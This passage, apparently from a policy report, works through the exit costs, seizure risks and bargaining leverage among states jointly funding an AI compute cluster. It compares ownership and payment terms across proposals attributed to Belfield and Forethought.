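Suppose five states each agree to pay $2 billion for a $10 billion cluster. They install all the chips at the start, and each state pays its share in four yearly instalments of $0.5 billion. The cluster's value falls evenly to zero over five years. Its running costs match those of similar clusters elsewhere, so they do not affect a state's decision to leave.

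After two years, each state's share of the cluster is worth $1.2 billion and it still owes $1.0 billion. What it loses by leaving depends on the terms:

- If it owns its racks outright, it takes them home and keeps paying for them. Leaving costs about nothing, apart from the move.
- If the members own the cluster in common and a departing state owes nothing more, it gives up a share worth $1.2 billion and saves $1.0 billion. Leaving costs $0.2 billion.
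- If the members own the cluster in common and the instalments remain due, as with ITER's construction costs, it gives up the $1.2 billion share and saves nothing. Leaving costs $1.2 billion.

| Years after installation | Value of share | Still unpaid | Cost of leaving: own racks | Cost of leaving: common ownership, no further debt | Cost of leaving: common ownership, instalments due |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
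| 1 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*All amounts are in billions of dollars for one state.*

A debt clause makes leaving much more expensive in the early years but has no effect by the fourth year, when the states have finished paying. Without the clause, leaving is always cheap, because the instalments roughly match the rate at which the chips lose value, so a state that leaves has paid for little more than it has used.

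The members could get the same effect as a debt clause by paying the full $2 billion at the start. A state that left after two years would again lose $1.2 billion, and nobody would have to collect money from a government that had already left. It would be difficult, though, to persuade five legislatures to approve the whole sum at once.

These figures assume that a government values its share at the market price. A government with no use for the compute would save $1.0 billion by leaving after two years under common ownership with no further debt, and would lose nothing it wanted. A debt clause would remove that financial reason to leave, but it wouldn't give the government a reason to take an interest in the project.

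#### Staging the upgrades

Under any of these terms, leaving costs nothing after five years, which is when each state must decide whether to spend another $2 billion. Replacing a fifth of the chips every year would avoid this. Each state would pay $0.4 billion a year, the same on average as before. Once the chips ranged from new to four years old, a state's share would be worth $1.2 billion just after each delivery and $0.8 billion just before the next. If the chips were under common ownership and members paid for them on delivery, leaving would then always cost at least $0.8 billion.

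Belfield and Forethought both propose raising money in stages, mainly so that members don't have to commit huge sums at the outset. Whether the stages would also discourage members from leaving depends on their timing. If Belfield's partners bought a whole new cluster every two years and passed the old chips on to member countries, an ally could leave just before any new purchase and lose little.

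#### If the lead partner controls the site

Suppose one of the five states hosts the whole cluster and shuts the others out after two years. The other four states' shares are worth $4.8 billion in total, and they still owe $4.0 billion. If they stop paying and the host has to cover their instalments, the host gains $0.8 billion and each of the others loses $0.2 billion. If they paid in full at the start, the host gains $4.8 billion and each of the others loses $1.2 billion.

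Paying in advance makes members reluctant to leave, but it also gives the host more to gain by expelling them. Russia was in this position at European XFEL because of its early payments. A debt clause would have the same drawback unless it cancelled members' debts when the host shut them out. None of the plans includes such an exception.

The allies in Belfield's proposal would be the most exposed to seizure, because all the clusters would be in the United States. Their main protection would be to refuse to pay for the next cluster. Forethought's plan limits the danger by putting half the compute in other countries. Since the United States would own 52 percent of the project, seizing everything on its territory would give it roughly what it had paid for. But it would therefore lose very little by leaving, as if it had owned its racks separately.

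The plan therefore relies on two other safeguards against an American exit. The leaders of every founding country could use switches to shut down the data centres, and the members would encrypt the model and divide the key so that six of the nine founders had to agree to unlock it. These safeguards could deter the United States from leaving, unless it could disable the switches or copy the unlocked model before the others noticed. The divided key would also let six allies unlock the model without American consent, which Congress might find hard to accept.

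#### If the others cannot replace a member

Finally, suppose one of the five states supplies the cluster's electricity and the others would need six months to replace it. The cluster loses $2 billion in value a year, so six idle months would waste $1 billion, of which $0.8 billion would fall on the other four. The supplier could demand almost $0.8 billion to stay, plus whatever a new power source would cost the others.

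But the state's own cost of leaving would be the same as before. If it owned its racks and could run them at home, it would lose nothing by leaving, so it would have a reason to stay only if it also needed something from the others. If every state's racks depended on irreplaceable parts from every other state, a state that took its racks home after two years would lose $1.2 billion, even with separate ownership. After four years it would lose only $0.4 billion, so the hardware would also need regular upgrades for this dependence to remain effective.

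In the American-led plans, members in the chip supply chain would be the hardest to replace. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, which makes machines that chipmakers cannot get elsewhere. Forethought includes the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany as founders largely for this reason. Their bargaining power comes from the chips the project has yet to buy, since installed chips would keep running without them. If the members replaced some chips every year, the United States would need these allies continually rather than once every five years. The allies might still hesitate to use that power. Belfield points out that those in East Asia rely on the United States for defence against China.
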